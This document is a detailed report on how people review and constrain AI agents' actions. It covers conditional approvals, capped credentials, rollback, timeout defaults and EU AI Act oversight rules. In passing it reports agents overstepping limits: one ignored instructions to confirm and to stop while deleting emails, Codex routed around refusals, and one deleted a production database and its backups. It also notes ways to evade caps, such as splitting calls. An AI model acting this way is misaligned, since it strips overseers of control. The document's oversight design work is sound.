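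The most likely reason for the reversal is that reviewers had more information at the later reviews. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, laboratory cultures, which can identify the bacteria, were available for 28% of early reviews and 53% of later ones. A doctor who got approval on the first day could also continue the drug after the results came back without having to justify it again.

The trial varied more than the timing. Two reviewers talking to a team face to face may be more persuasive than one person who grants or withholds approval. An antibiotic is also fairly easy to stop, so a reviewer could accept a 57% error rate on the first day if a couple of days on the wrong drug usually does little damage. The same rate would be intolerable for payments that an agent can't get back.

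Anderson and colleagues had planned a similar comparison at four community hospitals in North Carolina, but the hospitals wouldn't accept strict approval in advance because their leaders believed doctors didn't want restrictions on their prescriptions. The researchers settled for a version in which doctors could give the first dose without approval but needed a pharmacist's approval to continue. They compared this with a review after about 72 hours, so both systems released the first dose before any review.

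Pharmacists judged 20% of prescriptions inappropriate at the early review and 41% at the later one. Antibiotic use fell below the previous year's level only with the later review. But doctors also ignored the pharmacist's advice more often at the later review, 31% of the time compared with 21% at the early one.

A larger study suggests the opposite. *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Mehta, Haynes and colleagues, 2016) followed 55,336 patients at a teaching hospital that replaced advance approval with later review. Antibiotic use fell steadily in the two years before the change and rose steadily in the two years after it. Patients also stayed in hospital longer after the change.

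The hospital had lifted its restrictions on many antibiotics but introduced later review for only three, leaving the others with neither. There was also no comparison group, so other changes at the same time may have contributed to the result. In Alberta, large hospitals stopped advance approval and all other checks on antibiotics in May 2022, and did not start a trial of later review until January 2023. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) found that use of the previously restricted drugs drifted upwards, but not by enough to rule out chance.

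A company that replaces an approval gate with later checks could easily repeat the Pennsylvania hospital's mistake of removing the gate for every kind of action and then checking only a few. The actions it does check may also be a biased sample. In Anderson's survey, 25 of 80 clinicians admitted they had at least once chosen an antibiotic outside the study to avoid dealing with the pharmacist. Codex similarly found another route after its user had refused several requests.

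## Releasing an agent's action under conditions

An agent's tool calls go through software before they reach the database, and that software can refuse a call that would break a reviewer's condition. If a reviewer lets an agent archive at most 100 records, the software refuses the request to archive the 101st.

Releasing an action under conditions works only if the software enforces those conditions, because an agent may ignore its instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

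### Seven conditions and how each one fails

| Condition | Applied to the deletion | What enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Only customers inactive for five years | Software compares the call's arguments with the limit | The call runs a script, and its arguments don't reveal what the script deletes |
| Volume or spending cap | At most 100 records | A counter the agent can't reset | It counts records per call, so 40 calls delete all 4,000 |
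| Expiry | Valid until 6 p.m. | A clock check when the call arrives | The data changes before the deadline |
| Trial on a sample | 100 random records first | A cap, plus a block on the rest | The sample is too small or isn't random |
| Delay | The deletion starts in 24 hours | A queue the agent can't skip | Nobody looks at the queue in time |
| Recoverable copy | An archive kept for 30 days | Software confirms the copy before it runs the call | The copy is incomplete, or the agent can delete it too |
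| Check before the next step | An invoice comparison before the rest of the list | Software withholds the next permission until it has the result | The check looks for the wrong thing, or relies on the agent's word |

Caps are harder to enforce when several agents share the work. In *AIP* (2026), a scheme for passing authority from one agent to another, each credential can carry a cap in dollars. But *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that this cap applies to each credential separately, and other software has to track the total. If an agent with a $500 cap gives two helpers the same cap, they could spend $1,000 between them.

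An expiry time is a crude way to stop people relying on an old approval, because the data can change before the approval expires. A customer may place an order at noon, three hours after the reviewer approved the deletion and six hours before the approval runs out. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the exact action and to a digital fingerprint of the data behind it. If the data has changed, the approval is no longer valid, and the software must reassess the action, fall back to a safer one or escalate. The fingerprint should cover only the relevant data. A busy shop's database changes so often that fingerprinting all of it would cancel nearly every approval within minutes.

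### Deleting 4,000 customers in stages

A reviewer could combine several of these conditions to release the customer deletion in steps. Archiving a record here means moving it from the live database to a store from which staff can restore it.

1. The software picks 100 of the 4,000 customers at random, and the agent archives them. It can't touch the other 3,900.
2. The software looks up open invoices for those 100. Over the next week, staff compare complaints from them with complaints from 100 listed customers who are still in the live database.
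3. If neither comparison reveals a problem, the agent archives the rest. Otherwise staff restore the affected customers, and the agent must correct the list before it continues.
4. Staff can restore any record for 30 days. The agent has no permission to delete anything from the archive.
5. After 30 days, the software asks the reviewer whether to delete the records permanently. If nobody answers, they stay in the archive.

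If 600 of the 4,000 customers have open invoices, the sample should include about 15 of them, and the chance that it includes none is less than one in ten million. Suppose it includes exactly 15. Staff restore them, the agent takes the other 585 off the list, and it then archives the remaining 3,315 customers. The mistake leaves 15 customers in the archive for a week at most, whereas approving the original call would have deleted all 600.

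A sample is much worse at finding rare mistakes. If only 40 of the 4,000 customers were wrongly on the list, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 36% of the time. If only five were, it would miss them all about 88% of the time. The software, rather than the agent, has to choose the sample, because an agent that started with the customers who had been inactive longest might find no open invoices among them.

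Complaints are a weaker signal than invoices. If each of the 15 wrongly archived customers had a 10% chance of complaining within a week, there would be about a 21% chance that none of them complained. Complaints are still worth watching because they can reveal a kind of mistake nobody thought to search for.

The 30-day limit helps only with mistakes that come to light within a month. A customer who orders once a year, at no particular time, has only about an 8% chance of ordering in that period. Keeping the archive for a year would cover far more of these customers, but it would defeat the purpose if the company was deleting the records to protect privacy.

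### Permission with duties attached

Conditional approval has a long history in access control, which governs who may use which computing resources. XACML, a language for access rules published by the standards body OASIS, separates the component that decides on a request from the one that enforces the decision. The deciding component can permit a request and attach obligations, which are actions the enforcing component must carry out. Under version 3.0, the enforcing component must deny access unless it understands every obligation and can fulfil them all.

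The answer for the deletion might be "permit", with an obligation to copy the 4,000 records to the archive. If the archive is full, the software blocks the deletion.

This strictness can do harm when the duty is less important than the action. In a 2004 message to an OASIS mailing list, one writer worried about a rule that gives doctors access provided that the system emails the patient. If email were down, a hospital that followed the standard would have to refuse surgeons an earlier X-ray. A participant in OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012) had run into a similar email problem in practice, and complained that the deciding component can't ensure that the enforcing component carries out the duty.

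Version 3.0 lets a rule carry "advice" instead, which the enforcing component may ignore. The 2024 draft of version 4.0 from OASIS keeps the distinction but marks it with a flag on a single kind of notice. Someone releasing an agent's deletion likewise has to decide whether each duty is binding. A missing backup should stop the deletion, while a failed email to the sales team probably shouldn't.

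XACML obligations suit duties that software can finish before it grants access, because the standard describes the enforcing component fulfilling them first. That component can copy 4,000 records before granting access, but it can't watch for complaints over the next 30 days. At most, it can schedule a reminder for someone else. The standard also doesn't define any particular obligation, so the meaning of "archive first" depends on what the builders of the two components have agreed.

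### Credentials that carry their own limits

A program usually proves its right to use an online service by presenting a credential, such as a secret key. Many credentials let whoever holds them do everything the original owner could. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential that contains a list of limits, which the service checks on every request.

Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. Suppose the database service has a secret key K. It creates a credential and adds two limits:

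s₀ = HMAC(K, credential's identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = archive")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time before 18:00")

The credential contains the identifier, the two limits and only the last code, s₂. An agent can add a third limit before it passes the credential to a helper, by using s₂ as the key for the next code. But it can't remove the time limit, because that requires s₁, which nobody can work out from s₂. The service knows K, so it can recalculate the whole chain and detect any tampering.

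A limit can also require proof from another system. For example, the database might accept a request to archive a customer only with fresh confirmation from the invoicing system that the customer owes nothing. This would have protected the 600 even if the reviewer had never noticed them, as long as whoever issued the credential had thought to require the invoice check.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because only that service knows K. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its limits, so Birgisson and colleagues suggest issuing ones that last only seconds or requiring fresh proof that they are still valid. The original design handles time bounds and restrictions on a tool's arguments, though *AIP* argues that macaroon limits are too simple to express these or budgets. A budget is harder because the credential doesn't record how much the agent has already spent.

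*AgentCap* (2026) deals with this by adding a gateway that tracks changing facts. Its signed tokens specify an expiry time, the number of calls allowed, steps that must come first and actions the agent may not combine. The gateway checks how many calls remain and whether anyone has revoked the token. In the staged deletion, the token for archiving the rest of the list could require the invoice comparison first.

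Payment systems have begun to use similar credentials. Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment*, part of a specification for purchases made by agents, describes a token limited to one use, one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. An agent with this token could still buy the wrong item from that merchant, but it couldn't spend more than the maximum amount.

All of these credentials depend on somebody turning a request into limits. *CAPMAS* (2026), which uses macaroons to pass authority between agents, argues that no finite list of permissions can capture everything people might ask for in ordinary language. The request "Delete the dormant customers" doesn't mention invoices. A credential that allowed the agent to delete only the customers on its list would still let it delete the 600 who were listed by mistake.

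### Approvals that keep their limits

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower version of "always allow" for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. A user can approve a request once or for the whole session. Session approval keeps any limits in the original permission, such as access to only one folder, so it saves the user from repeated prompts without expanding what the skill may do.

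The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 skills into which an attacker had inserted harmful instructions. With instructions written to blend in, attacks succeeded in 35.3% of runs without SkillGuard and 20.7% with it. With blunt instructions, the rate fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. But no users took part, and the researchers automatically approved every permission a skill had declared. The results therefore measure the effect of checking actions against declared permissions, not the benefit of session approvals. An attack that needed only permissions the skill had already declared could still succeed.

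*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which lets users choose how far an approval extends. When an agent tries to search a file, for example, the user can approve searches in that file only or in its whole folder. ConLeash allows later calls that stay within the approved limits and asks the user again about any that go beyond them. For each call, it checks where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does to it.

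A replay of 50 real sessions from six developers covered 1,435 tool calls. In 291 of them, the agent went beyond what the user had approved earlier.

| Approval system | Calls beyond the earlier approval that it caught |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool | 0 of 291 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 of 291 |
| ConLeash | 278 of 291 (95.5%) |

The comparison favours ConLeash, because its designers decided what counted as going beyond an approval. Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, and many of the 291 may have been harmless. In one session, though, auto mode allowed an agent working on one project to delete a folder belonging to another.

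When ConLeash catches a call, it usually prompts the user, who may approve it without reading. The 291 calls are a fifth of the total, so users would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every call, but still many. In a separate test with 16 people, participants chose lasting approvals 3.5 times as often when they could limit them. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that people will use narrower permissions, but participants also gave more lasting approvals.

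Users can also set absolute rules, such as "never send files outside this folder to external recipients". In tests on mostly artificial sessions, ConLeash stopped 341 of 356 steps that broke such a rule. It had trouble with rules it couldn't express, including "never add external attendees to calendar events", because it couldn't tell a company's own email addresses from outside ones. A language model must translate each call into ConLeash's categories before ordinary software can apply the rules, so a mistranslation can cause a wrong decision. None of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed comes with a proof that its software enforces its rules correctly, although 11 define the rules with formal methods.

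### Undoing what an agent has done

A saga, a database design from 1987, splits a long task into steps and pairs each with another step that compensates for it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the first three in reverse order. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies this idea to agents and distinguishes between what an agent knows and what it has changed in the world, because the two must be undone differently.

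*AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent and its surroundings to an earlier point together, and keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. If software restored only the database, the agent's own record would still show that it had deleted the customers, and it might go on to the next step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works, and a way to undo outside effects such as payments in even fewer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that rollback also depends on the tools, which have to provide their own compensating actions.

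Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how far somebody could reverse their effects.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
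| Irreversible | Nothing works | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are irreversible and only 15% are fully restorable. The researchers made these draft labels with AI assistance. One researcher reviewed a selection of 148 labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He agreed with 75 and thought 67 were too optimistic, so the true share of restorable tools could be smaller.

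Software can restore something exactly only if it has a complete record of the earlier state and permission to write it back without anyone's help. Nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. An archive of deleted customer records fails this last requirement if, for example, the company has told any of those customers that it closed their accounts.

Restoring even a complete copy can erase later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both changes. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit, and stopped for a person when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line. Restoring a whole customer database from a 20-day-old copy would likewise erase 20 days of orders, so staff need to be able to restore individual customers' records.

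Undo commands can also fail in ways a reviewer wouldn't expect. Databases have a command that cancels recent changes, but one tool in the experiments made its changes final before it reported back, so the command had nothing to cancel. The backup copy also has to be out of the agent's reach. Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call.

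One way to avoid these problems is to refuse any action that can't be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed action, and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. The test used six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models did better on airline tasks, but the model that scored highest on those tasks without the gate did worse with it. Its score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on shop tasks.

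A capable agent presumably makes fewer mistakes for the gate to stop, and many legitimate requests require actions that can't be undone. The scores measure whether the agent finished the task correctly, not how much harm the gate prevented.

### Actions that no later condition can repair

Deleting a message an agent has sent doesn't make the reader forget it. The same is true of disclosed data, such as a password or a medical record. If a payment settles at once, the payer may depend on the recipient to return the money, and a refund doesn't compensate a business that missed payroll in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the stored message.

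Conditions that apply beforehand can still help. Mail software could hold a message for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it. Sending an announcement to 50 of 5,000 customers first limits a mistake to those 50. But a small first batch doesn't protect the other customers if the attachment contains the whole customer list, and a ten-minute delay doesn't help if the user is away.

Chains of steps are a different problem, because each step may be harmless by itself while the whole chain can do harm, as when the agent copied raw invoice rows into an ordinary-looking report for the auditor. ConLeash handles such chains by marking sensitive data and keeping the mark when the agent compresses or copies the data. The forbidden combinations in *AgentCap* could also stop a chain, if whoever wrote the rules had thought of that combination.

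Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar idea by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 successful attacks, they could identify the action that achieved the attacker's goal. Software that asks before writing but not before reading would have asked about 18 of these actions. Their guard also asks before a call that could send data out if the agent has already read something, and it would have asked about all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have raised the number of prompts only from 1,895 to 1,904.

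All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. That treatment makes sense because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The guard would only have asked the user, and the replay can't show how the user would have answered.

### Checks that need a person later

Permit conditions often fail because nobody inspects the site. Software can avoid this problem by checking a condition, such as a record count or a date, when the agent's call arrives, but it can't check a vague one such as "make sure these customers are really dormant".

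Conditions that apply after the action again depend on people, but software can give them a reason to act. In the staged deletion, the agent can't archive the other 3,900 customers until somebody has compared the complaints, so a user who wants the job finished has a reason to make sure the comparison is done. The FDA can similarly require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval.

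That pressure is weaker before the final step. Archived customers are already out of the way, so their records might stay in the archive for years, just as some buildings stay occupied under temporary certificates. This is usually harmless. Having the software delete the records on day 30 unless somebody objected would be much riskier, because they would be permanently lost if nobody read the report.

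Asking the reviewer again doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In Yan's study, one group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148 actions that exceeded its task, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. The prompt on day 30 should therefore show the reviewer something new, such as the number of customers who placed an order and so had to be restored by staff.

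## Combining the answers in one review procedure

Approving or blocking an action settles it, but the other answers leave it open. A question may never get a reply, an agent can keep resubmitting a bad list, and archived records can wait years for someone to confirm their deletion. A company that offers reviewers all of these answers needs a procedure that leads to a final decision on every proposal.

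### States and transitions

Software already tracks an agent's tasks in a similar way. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a page of developer documentation, lists the states a task can be in. A task marked "input required" is interrupted and can continue, while the completed, failed and cancelled states are final. The table below applies the same idea to a single tool call. It is an untested sketch, and the time limits are only examples.

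| State | What happens next | Limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The reviewer picks an answer | 1 hour | Blocked |
| Held for information | The reply arrives, and the reviewer sees the proposal again with the reply attached | 1 hour, one hold per version | Blocked |
| Amended | Software repeats its checks on the edited call, a second person approves anything the edit added, and the call runs | 1 hour | Blocked |
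| Returned | The agent submits a new version with the changes marked | 10 minutes, three versions in all | Blocked |
| Released under conditions | The work finishes, or a breach stops it and the rest goes back to the reviewer as a new version | Set by the conditions | Stays at the stage it has reached |
| Executed | Nothing | – | – |
| Blocked | Nothing | – | – |

Review restarts whenever what the reviewer judged changes. That includes a new version from the agent, a broken condition, and a change in the data the call depends on, such as a new order from a customer on the deletion list. Each restart uses up one of the three versions.

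Under these limits, a version can take at most four hours: one each for the first look, the hold, the second look and the check on an edit. Three versions and two ten-minute revisions take at most 12 hours and 20 minutes. The software will have run or blocked the action by then, unless the reviewer releases it in stages.

A limit of three versions allows two revisions. If each revision has a 70% chance of passing, the figure used earlier, 9% of returned proposals are still wrong after the second revision. If the chance is only 40%, 36% are still wrong, and the reviewer would probably do better to rewrite the instructions or do the job by hand.

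The software should count versions by task. If it counted by call, an agent could reset the count by splitting the deletion in two or putting it in a script. Matching calls that touch the same records would catch some of these attempts, but an agent that found a quite different route, as Codex did after several refusals, would still get a new count.

### What silence means

Agno, a toolkit for building agents, lets the developer choose whether the software approves the step, skips it or cancels the whole workflow when nobody answers in time. Its guide *Timeout* recommends approval when the output is low-risk and delay would cause problems, and cancellation for critical steps. By default there is no deadline, so the workflow waits indefinitely.

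Treating silence as approval has the same value as approving without looking. With the earlier figures, where a good action is worth +10 and a harmful one −90, it is better than refusing only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If staff could undo the harm, so that a harmful action was worth −5 instead, the threshold would rise to 67%. It is therefore reasonable to count silence as approval for renaming files, but rarely for deleting them.

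Approving requests automatically when the reviewer misses a deadline also gives the proposer a reason to send them when no one is likely to respond. If training rewards an agent for finished tasks, and requests sent at 3 a.m. always go through, training could favour sending doubtful requests then. California counts a building application as complete if the agency misses its deadline, which protects builders from slow officials. An agent has no such claim to protection, although its user loses time when a harmless request expires.

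Automatically rejecting a request when nobody answers is not always safe. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, documentation for a platform that runs agents in industry, gives an example in which an agent asks to stop a production line because a measurement has failed quality checks. The reviewer can approve, reject, or choose "Hold — send technician first". If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. Whether that is safe depends on what the line is making, so the developer has to consider what happens if the agent does nothing.

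Defaults matter here because developers often leave them unchanged. On HiveMQ's platform, an action goes ahead by default if no one answers within five minutes. HiveMQ lists this default for every level of oversight, including the strictest, which it describes as one where nothing runs without explicit approval. It recommends that developers set the default to "reject" at that level, but if a developer forgets, the actions that most need human review might run without it.

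Agno's deadline poses a different risk, because no timer runs in the background. The software checks the time only when someone resumes the workflow, and if the deadline has passed, it applies the timeout setting. If a reviewer rejects an email after six minutes and the limit was five, the software could therefore approve it instead.

The log should distinguish a reviewer's refusal from a failure to answer. HiveMQ suggests rejecting on timeout when a company needs a record of a human decision, but the log then shows a refusal when nobody has made a decision. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them through, makes a similar distinction for answers to an agent's questions. "Decline" means that the user explicitly said no, and "cancel" means that the user dismissed the question without choosing.

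### People who chose to decide later

Reviewers can also put off a decision deliberately. Yan tested the effects of this in an August 2026 experiment with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

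People in one group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. Before the day began, people in the third group wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

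| | Approved each action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most necessary actions.

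The rules accounted for few of the overreaching actions that ran. Of those 148 actions, 15 ran automatically and participants approved the rest by hand. Most of the 140 rules were set to "ask", with 16 set to "never" and 10 to "allow".

Private information is the clearest case, because both actions that read it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 resulting requests. Some had said beforehand that the assistant should never do such things. Across all categories, there were 56 cases in which a participant had said "never" to a similar example, set the rule to "ask", and was then asked to approve the action. Participants approved it in 24 of those cases.

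Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything. Strict participants who chose "never" didn't get prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest, but this can't fully explain the result because the 39.6% includes everything their rules blocked. Perhaps people who had set a rule felt they had already been careful, but the study didn't ask for their reasons.

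It also can't show that postponing a decision caused the weaker blocking, because the groups differed in when people decided, what they decided about and how many prompts they saw. Nothing real was at stake. Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers joined in a later, nonrandom round of recruitment, though the gap was slightly larger in the original randomized sample, at 25.0 points.

An "ask" rule also differs from a request for information, which should bring back a fact. The rule only repeats the same question later. Nobody in the study could request information. The results are a reason to distrust delay by itself, so the procedure above returns a held proposal to the reviewer only when there is a reply to read.

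Yan suggests another option for reversible actions: a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This is a form of approval by silence and suits the same low-risk actions.

### Which answers to show

Three properties of an action determine which answers are useful beyond approve and block:

- If a smaller version could safely go ahead by itself, let the reviewer amend the action.
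- If someone could undo it, or the software could make it undoable first, offer release under conditions.
- If a fact that somebody can look up would settle the doubt, offer a request for information.

Every block should also have room for a reason and a "send me a new version" box for returning the action for correction.

| Action | Can it be divided? | Can it be undone? | Would a fact settle the doubt? | Answers beyond approve and block |
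|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 4,000 customer records | Yes | If the software archives them first | Yes: who has open invoices | Amend, release, ask |
| Pay an $8,000 invoice | No | No | Yes: whether the bank details match those on file | Ask |
| Switch a shop to a new checkout page | No | Yes | No, until customers use it | Release |
| Post publicly that the user is going away | No | No | No | None |

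The post is one of the overreaching actions in Yan's study. Some people will see it before the user can take it down, and the user already knows whether they are willing to let colleagues and potential burglars read it. They could reword it, but they have no reason to spend time on that if they never asked for a post.

The reviewer might allow the new checkout page for a day and have the software restore the old one if completed sales fall by a tenth. The shop would still lose the sales that failed before then, so the switch counts as reversible only if the shop can tolerate a few hours of such losses.

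The rule helps mainly by removing one of the reviewer's options. A reviewer who feels uneasy about the $8,000 payment may be tempted to release it on condition that someone checks the details afterwards, when the money has already gone. Without that option, the reviewer has to check first or block the payment.

Someone other than the agent has to label the actions, because otherwise the agent could choose which responses the reviewer can give to its proposals. The company can label most tools once, though some labels will be wrong, as some of Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels probably were. One tool may also need several labels. A command line, for example, can rename a file or erase a disk, so the software would have to check the arguments of each call.

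### The reviewer's time

As an illustration, suppose a reviewer gets 60 requests an hour and spends 20 seconds on each, for a total of 20 minutes. If the reviewer instead amends three requests, asks a question about three others and attaches conditions to three more, the work takes longer. At 3 minutes for each amendment and 2 minutes for each question or set of conditions, those nine requests take 21 minutes. The other 51 take 17 minutes, which brings the total to 38.

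The 20-second figure may be too high. Participants in Yan's study took about 9 seconds for each prompt that came from an "ask" rule, while Hossain's volunteers took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the display. At 9 seconds per prompt, the hour's reviews would take about 29 minutes with the longer answers and 9 minutes without them, so the longer answers would more than triple the work.

Removing easy requests doesn't fully offset the extra time. Even if software handled all 51 of the quick ones, the nine longer answers would still take a minute more than the original 60 approvals did. That time might be better spent, because all of it would go to actions with some real doubt about them. A company that adds response options without removing any prompts is asking for nearly twice as much attention from reviewers, whose attention already declines over a session.

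At 120 requests an hour with the same mix, the reviewer would need 76 minutes to answer an hour's requests. About 25 requests would go unanswered every hour, and their outcome would depend on the timeout setting. HiveMQ warns that when an agent runs on a schedule, requests from several runs pile up if the timeout is longer than the gap between runs. It suggests prompting the reviewer only when the situation calls for it, for example when the agent's stated confidence is below 0.85. A confidence threshold works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

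There is little evidence about how people cope with such workloads over months. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research up to the end of August 2026, notes that tests of the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI don't show whether supervision that relies heavily on approvals still works over long periods or with many tasks.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

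The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and border control. An agent that tidies a customer database would usually fall outside it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, a provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

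- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The article doesn't mention holding a decision until a question is answered, returning a proposal for correction or releasing it under conditions. It doesn't mention amending either, although a reviewer who replaces an agent's list with a shorter one has arguably overridden the output. The article doesn't forbid any of these answers, but a provider could probably satisfy much of its list with approve, block and a stop button.

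"Reverse" is harder to satisfy with buttons, because no one can reverse the deletion of 4,000 records unless a copy exists. For an agent, archives and staged releases help more than a longer menu of responses. Stopping in a safe state is also hard to achieve with a button, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it worse off than if it had finished.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Requiring a second person to approve whatever an edit adds is a milder version of this rule. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally to keep the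 system's automatic logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

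Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), offers guidance on human oversight until the standard on logging, transparency and oversight is ready. That standard could still specify in more detail than Article 14 which answers an overseer should be able to give.

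### What a deployer should log

Five measures would show whether the procedure is working.

| Measure | Calculation | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Harmful proposals that review stopped or made harmless, divided by all harmful proposals | Planted test actions |
| False blocks | Harmless, useful proposals that review stopped, divided by all harmless, useful proposals | A second look at a random sample of decisions |
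| Errors added by edits | Edited calls in which the edit caused a new fault, divided by all edited calls | The original call, kept beside the one that ran |
| Unanswered questions | Questions whose deadline passed without a reply, divided by all questions | The time of each question and reply |
| Breached conditions | Releases that broke a condition, divided by all releases that someone checked | Automatic checks, and a separate count of releases nobody checked |

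The separate count in the last row keeps reviewers from treating unchecked actions as compliant, which would be an easy mistake to make with the wetland files. If a company releases 100 actions, checks 20 and finds one breach, the breach rate among those checked is 5%. Including the other 80 would lower it to 1%.

Measuring a catch rate requires planted actions because nobody knows how many real harmful ones got through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work and treating a missed error as a signal for a break, a change of task or retraining. The software must prevent a planted action from running even if the reviewer approves it. Some planted actions should be partly right, such as a list in which 15% of the names are wrong. If every planted action is plainly dangerous, the test only measures how well reviewers block, and the company can't learn whether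 offering options beyond approving and blocking helps.

Estimating the catch rate precisely also takes many planted actions. If reviewers catch 15 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Narrowing that range to about five points either way would take nearly 300 planted actions.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or stay just as short when the agent's work becomes more complex. They warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever is measured. For example, a reviewer judged on unanswered questions can stop asking them. Another check they propose could reveal this by tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, since someone who has stopped asking has probably stopped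 reviewing.
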